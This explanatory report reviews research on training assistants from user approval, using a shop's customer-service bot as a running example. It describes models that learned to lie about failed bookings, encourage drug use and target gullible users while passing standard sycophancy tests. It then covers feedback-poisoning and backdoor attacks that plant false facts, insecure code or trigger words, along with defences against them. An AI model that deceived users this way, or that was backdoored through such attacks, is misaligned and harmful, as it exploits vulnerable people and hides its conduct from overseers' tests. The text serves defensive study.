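The researchers tested weaker clues only when half of the users were gameable. The model learned to target people by their favourite colour, red or blue, even faster than by gullibility. It made more mistakes when users' messages differed only subtly, or didn't differ until the second message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. These results show that ordinary users can be harmed when a model guesses wrong, but not that it could use subtle clues to find gameable users who make up only 2% of the total.

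### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in safety data (standard examples of harmless and harmful replies). This helped little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They then used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. One version used general instructions, another used a list of principles, and a third removed anything that scored above 2 on a harm scale of 1 to 5. A fourth kept the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and using the harm score and negative examples together didn't give the sum of their separate benefits.

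The fourth filter resembles Cursor's fix for invalid commands, but GPT-4o mini could not recognise manipulation with certainty, as software can when it checks for an invalid command.

It often failed to do so in the booking scenario, although it could see the tool's error and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the filtered model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Any single reply like this could be sincere advice, which makes the pattern hard to spot.

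Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and political scenarios. The filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful conduct from the borderline ones that remained. The blog post suggests a possible explanation: if users consistently rate slightly worse replies above slightly better ones, a model may learn to prefer worse replies in general and end up behaving worse than any example it was trained on. Removing every clearly harmful example would then not be enough to prevent harmful conduct.

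### What the usual tests missed

The researchers gave their trained models two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and RealToxicityPrompts, a toxicity test. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers, and the second measures how much it changes the model's feedback on a piece of work. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse.

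| Model | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The model that lied about bookings scored the same on the tests as the original. The one that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better. The one with added safety data scored best, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario.

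These tests contain no sign that the user is gullible, so they don't trigger a selective model's bad behaviour. In a comment under the blog post, someone who appears to be one of the researchers guesses that scores would be much worse if the test questions included the gullible profile. The shop could try this by running its tests with real customers' stored memories in the context.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models with human participants instead of fixed questions. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Measuring these separately is useful because people can resist a manipulative reply or be persuaded by an honest one.

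Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying, it usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, they wrote in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine. The model concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. The training had never included written reasoning, so it hadn't rewarded these arguments directly.

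### How far the results reach

Williams and colleagues designed their scenarios so that manipulation would be rewarded. Unlike in real life, the booking system fails every time, and people who skip transplant medication reliably enjoy doing so. The researchers say they wanted to show what could happen in plausible settings, not how often it does.

The simulated users are another reason for doubt, because in three of the scenarios Llama 3 8B was both the rater and the model in training. It may partly have learned to please another copy of itself. El and Zou (2025) are more optimistic about simulated users in *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper on misalignment in models that compete for audiences. They cite studies in which language models reproduce aspects of human thinking. Even if simulations match people well on average, they may not show how a gullible minority would rate a chatbot.

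Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The evaluators weren't customers, and the model knew nothing about them individually, so it couldn't target the most trusting.

The small size of the models tested is a less serious limitation than it might seem, because problematic behaviour also rose significantly when the researchers repeated the experiment with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Still, all of these models are small by current standards. A more capable model might recognise bad requests more reliably, but it might also be better at recognising who can be fooled. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was too unstable to show whether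 manipulation would get worse.

User approval was the only reward, which is the biggest difference from commercial practice. Meta combined love reactions with scores for helpfulness and safety, and its assistant developed misplaced goodbyes and became modestly less helpful, but didn't show the extreme conduct seen here. That suggests other rewards can restrain the effect. But Meta's published results are averages, which could hide different treatment of a small group. OpenAI also combined several rewards in its flattering update, and they didn't prevent the flattery.

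### Training only on praised conversations

Leaving out complaints doesn't avoid the problem. A shop that collects only kind comments has no bad ratings, so it couldn't use KTO as Williams and colleagues did. But in early experiments they trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, which is route (c) repeated in a loop. They report similar results, although the training was slower and less reliable.

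Suppose the shop's payment system sometimes fails while the assistant is processing a refund. The assistant usually admits this, but in 10% of cases it claims that the money is on its way. Customers who hear the truth leave a kind comment 0.2% of the time. Those who hear the lie do so 2% of the time, because they write their thanks before checking their bank accounts. If the model copies the praised chats perfectly, each round of training multiplies the odds of a lie by ten:

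$$\frac{P_n(\text{lie})}{P_n(\text{truth})}=\frac{1}{9}\times 10^{\,n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds. The share of lies rises from 10% to 53% after one round and 92% after two. A filter that catches 80% of the lies cuts the multiplier from ten to two, but the share still reaches 47% after three rounds. With these invented numbers, the filter has to catch at least 90% of the lies to stop their share from growing.

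The shop's payment records show whether each refund went through, so they are a better check than another model's opinion. The shop could discard any praised chat in which the assistant's claim doesn't match the records, and it could also wait until the money has arrived before counting a kind comment. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using simulated hindsight to fix a related problem in training on human feedback. If someone had rated the Skyline Vista reply after the couple arrived at the restaurant, the lie would have received a low rating.

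The booking experiment suggests that if the assistant can no longer earn thanks by falsely claiming that a refund went through, it may learn to persuade customers that they don't want one. Those chats could end with a kind comment and leave no failed payment in the records. To catch this, the shop would have to count how many customers give up their claims after each round of training, and ask some of them why.

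## Users who steer a model through their votes

Users can manipulate a model that learns from their approval by planting claims or habits through their ratings and comments, which is called feedback poisoning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated one ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. Training a small model on that user's feedback changed how it answered multiple-choice questions and wrote code for all users, though planted false facts seldom appeared in its free-text answers.

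The experiment resembles the shop's remedy because both train the model on replies that a user approved of. But in the experiment, the model wasn't hostile, the attacker also gave downvotes, and the researchers built the feedback logs themselves instead of collecting votes from a live service.

Earlier experiments poisoned feedback in narrower ways. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) planted unwanted suggestions in a code assistant with as few as 9 poisoned examples out of 85,082. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned 0.5% of a reward model's preference data, and the model then tended to favour harmful replies whenever a secret word appeared. They had to poison about 5% for the effect to survive in the finished assistant.

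Microsoft's chatbot Tay (2016) is a well-known example of users trying to teach a bot to misbehave. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions Tay but doesn't establish how much the bot learned from its users, so the example provides little evidence of what poisoned feedback can do.

### Invented facts, false news and insecure code

An attacker with an ordinary account has to get the model to produce the unwanted content some of the time, then upvote it and downvote the alternative, because they can't write the model's replies themselves. Hillel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr 7B on 2,000 examples, 200 from a simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

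The researchers tried to plant a description of an invented animal, false financial news (such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index) and code that skips a security check when connecting to a website. They then asked the model about these subjects without the attacker's prompts.

| Planted content | Chosen over the correct option | Appeared in free-text answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the attack (5% before) | Only with far more poisoned feedback |
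| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Only with far more poisoned feedback |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so some of these rates show only that the model had stopped preferring the correct answer. In free-text answers, the false facts had no visible effect with up to 5,000 training examples, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers contained planted content.

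Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier to corrupt because the model could already write the insecure version, and the attack only had to make it do so more often. If so, an attacker could more easily push the shop's assistant towards something it already does, such as granting refunds, than teach it a new fact about the company.

The attack barely changed scores on TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU exam questions, so a general ability test wouldn't have revealed it. It worked less well with DPO, for which the paper reports poisoned choices in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and planted content in 5% of free-text answers, although it calls the effects comparable to KTO's. It is unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either is far below KTO's 51%.

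All the trained models were small. The researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the votes, but it produced the planted content in 43% of 150 attempts, so an attacker could get a stronger model to write something to upvote.

### Why honest votes may not drown out the attacker

A few malicious votes can influence a model even when honest feedback far outnumbers them. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned examples were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

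Their explanation is that ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects. Let $v$ be the direction in which the weights must move to make the false claim more likely. For small changes, the total push in that direction is roughly

$$N_p\,(g_p\cdot v)+N_c\,(g_c\cdot v)$$

$N_p$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $g_p$ and $g_c$ are the average changes to the weights that each kind produces. The dot product measures how far a change goes in the direction $v$. Thanks for help with a coat size has almost no bearing on a false claim about refunds, so $g_c\cdot v$ is close to zero and more such thanks won't cancel the claim, though honest feedback about refunds could. Hillel and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and didn't measure the directions.

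They call the changes persistent because the changes appear in later chats without the attacker's prompts. They didn't continue training on clean feedback to see whether the changes would fade. Sun and colleagues ran this test on their code assistant. When 0.01% of one round's examples were poisoned, all three planted behaviours disappeared within four rounds of clean training. When 1% were poisoned, the behaviours still appeared in 31% to 96% of tests after four clean rounds. Poisoning the last round as well brought back the behaviours that had faded.

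### Why kindness is no protection

Suppose someone writes to the shop, "Thank you, you were so patient! You explained that I can return my coat up to a year after buying it." The shop's policy allows returns for 30 days. A filter that checks only tone would accept this comment, and so might an employee looking for kind comments to show the assistant.

If the shop pastes the comment into the model's context, the model reads the false policy there, and the attacker doesn't need to wait for training. Sun and colleagues tested a similar attack on a code assistant based on GPT-3.5 that added examples from earlier users' feedback to the model's context. Instructions planted in that feedback led the assistant to suggest dangerous commands and display spam.

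If the shop trains on praised replies instead, the attacker has to get the assistant to state the false policy and then thank it. The thanks can sound sincere and contain no false claim, because the false policy is in the reply that the shop trains on.

Selecting kind comments also makes the attacker's share larger. The shop had 100,000 chats, of which 3,841 made it into the curated set, including 41 refund disputes. Suppose an attacker adds 100 fake disputes and leaves a kind comment after each:

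| Group of chats | Share that is fake |
| --- | --- |
| All chats | 0.1% |
| Chats with kind comments | 2.5% |
| Refund disputes with kind comments | 71% |

The attacker would then supply most of the examples of how to handle a dispute, the skill the shop wants its assistant to learn.

Ju and colleagues tested a related problem in a classifier that labels messages as safe or unsafe. In one condition, half of the users sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, for example because they contained no swear words, and labelled them all as safe. The classifier's error rate was 21% without any defence. None of the six defences improved on that, and five made it worse, with error rates of 28% to 38%, possibly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A folder of kind comments also lacks correctly labelled bad examples, because everything in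 it counts as good.

### Limits on each account

The simplest defence is to limit how many comments from each account can enter training. If an attack needs $N$ examples and the limit is $k$ per account, the attacker needs at least $N/k$ accounts. Hillel and colleagues' attack used 100 examples, so it would need at least 100 accounts under a limit of one, though they didn't test such a limit.

Evidence about the limits of vote manipulation comes mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous replies. These votes affect a leaderboard, not a model's training. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers estimated from simulations that roughly a thousand malicious votes could change the rankings. The site already had rate limits and bot protection, and its developers were adding logins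 and further checks. The researchers calculated that these defences would make attacks much more expensive. The developers knew of no real attacks, so the estimate hasn't been tested against one.

A shop with only one assistant would get less protection from rate limits than Chatbot Arena does, because every chat gives an attacker a chance to vote on that assistant. In one simulation of Chatbot Arena, raising a model from fifth place to first took about 3,100 votes but 206,000 interactions, because the site chose models at random and the attacker had to wait for the target model to appear.

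Limits on feedback per account also offer little protection if accounts are free. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 10 accounts could manipulate a code assistant with 100,000 users, if every account gave the same amount of feedback. The shop could accept comments only from customers with a completed order, so each fake account would need to make at least one purchase.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, look for limits that they can prove, even for an attacker who watches every update and adapts. A running average shows the idea. Suppose each new rating $z_t$ changes the current estimate $\theta_t$ by a small step $\eta$:

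$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_t+\eta z_t$$

If a share $\varepsilon$ of the ratings comes from the attacker, and no rating can be further than $d$ from the true average $\mu$, then in the long run

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\theta]-\mu\,\right|\le \varepsilon d$$

An attacker who gives 2% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 can therefore shift the expected average by at most 0.02. A language model's answer to a single question is not protected by this limit, because the attacker may supply most of the feedback on that question. Bose and colleagues worked out bounds for averages and simple linear classifiers, and applied them to a small linear reward model. They leave neural networks trained on human feedback to future work.

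### Deciding which users to trust

A company can also judge users by their record. Ju and colleagues trained classifiers on part of the data and counted how often each user's labels differed from the classifiers' predictions. They removed users whose labels differed too often, then removed any remaining labels that didn't match the predictions.

When half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, this cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Removing exactly the trolls' data would have cut it to 8%. In a separate test on conversations with BlenderBot 3, judging users by all their messages identified bad messages better than judging each message alone. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) likewise recommends giving less weight to users who repeatedly provide bad feedback.

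The benchmark included about ten labelled messages per user. A customer who leaves one thank-you note a year has no such record, and an attacker with 100 accounts could make each account look like that customer's.

### Duplicates and coordinated groups

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports simulations in which temporarily ignoring users who had cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from a simple attack. Attackers who behaved more like ordinary voters were harder to stop, and a statistical test for unusual voting caught one of them only about 20% of the time. The best attacks still gained more than six places in the ranking after a filter discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results.

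Checks on the text haven't done better. Sun and colleagues' poisoned code got past filters for near-duplicates and badly formed examples. They then tried three existing methods for detecting poisoned data. The one that caught the most planted content found 55% of it, but also threw away 46% of the clean data.

Coordination can help the defender if several people rate the same reply. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe, with five users for each message. A statistical method called latent class analysis then estimated both the correct labels and how reliable each user was. Once it has estimated the users' reliability, the probability that a message belongs to class $c$ is

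$$P(c\mid z)\propto P(c)\prod_u P(z_u\mid c)$$

where $z_u$ is user $u$'s label and the product runs over everyone who rated the message.

A user who is wrong 95% of the time is very informative. Suppose 10% of messages are unsafe and such a user labels one as safe. The probability that it's unsafe rises to 68%, or to 98% if a second, equally unreliable user agrees. A user who answers at random doesn't change the probability. In the simulations, the method worked well even when 90% of users were trolls who consistently gave the wrong label, but it failed when the trolls answered mostly at random. It also had to assume that most messages were safe, because agreement alone can't show which group is labelling correctly.

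The shop couldn't apply this method to its customers' kind comments, because each customer sees only their own chat and the method needs every rater to have used both labels. The shop could instead ask several customers or employees to rate the same anonymised replies, including bad ones, though Ilagan notes that sharing users' conversations raises privacy concerns.

### Reviewing content, comparing models and rolling back

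A person who knows the returns policy could spot the false one-year limit immediately. At three minutes each, the 141 praised disputes in the poisoned set would take about seven hours to review, and all 3,941 praised chats would take nearly 200 hours. The shop could start with chats that mention money, deadlines or exceptions to its policy, and check the assistant's replies as well as the comments. Human review of content is still only a proposal in this research. Ju and colleagues mention that trusted users could police others, as Wikipedia's editors do, but they didn't test it. Subtle problems such as insecure code would need expert reviewers.

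The shop could also train two copies of its assistant, one with the new feedback and one without, and compare them. Hillel and colleagues' before-and-after tests show that this can reveal planted claims, but the researchers knew which claims to look for. Rando and Tramèr found that reward models still scored normally on ordinary test conversations when up to 10% of their training data was poisoned, because the bad behaviour depended on a secret word.

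A shop has an advantage here, because its policies cover a limited number of subjects. It could ask both copies about every rule on returns, refunds and delivery, using free-text questions as well as multiple-choice ones. It could also take replies from old chats and calculate how much the new feedback changed each one's probability:

$$\Delta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{with}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{without}}(y\mid x)}$$

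Here $x$ is the customer's message and $y$ is the reply. Staff could first read the replies whose likelihood increased most, and check them for false promises. None of these studies tested this comparison as a defence, and it could still miss a secret trigger.

If the shop finds a problem, it can completely undo the training by restoring the previous weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o's flattering update in about a day, although that wasn't an attack. The planted comments stay in the shop's folder after a rollback, so the next round of training could bring the problem back. The shop would need to keep the old weights and a record of which comments went into each version. It would also have to clear any planted comments from the assistant's stored memories, which restoring the weights doesn't change.

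### When the curator hides complaints

Whoever selects the feedback has more influence than an outside attacker. As a control, Hillel and colleagues put false claims directly into the training data as approved answers. The model then chose the false claims in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave them in 93% of free-text answers. An employee who chooses or edits the shop's training examples has similar access.

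That employee needn't mean any harm. If the shop wants to reduce refunds, its staff may prefer comments such as "Thanks for explaining so kindly why I couldn't get my money back." Some of the refusals customers thanked the assistant for will have been wrong. Training on those refusals could make the assistant more polite but less fair, even though every comment in the folder is genuine.

Curation can also hide the cause of the hostility. The assistant may call customers liars because of an instruction to treat late complaints as possible fraud. Staff who read complaints from honest customers could find that instruction and fix it in minutes. If they saw only thank-you messages, they would keep training the model and leave the instruction in place.

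Defences against trolls can add to this problem, because they often treat disagreement as a sign of bad faith. When Ju and colleagues ran their most successful method on data with no trolls, it removed some honest users' labels, which raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. If the assistant is hostile only to customers with refund disputes, those customers' complaints will disagree with most of the shop's feedback and may look like trolling.

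The shop could send every complaint to the people who maintain the assistant, whether or not it uses the complaint for training. It could also have someone other than the curator read a random sample of the discarded comments. If 2% of them report a real fault, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of those, since $1-0.98^{200}\approx0.98$. These are proposals too, and a sample can only include complaints the shop has kept.
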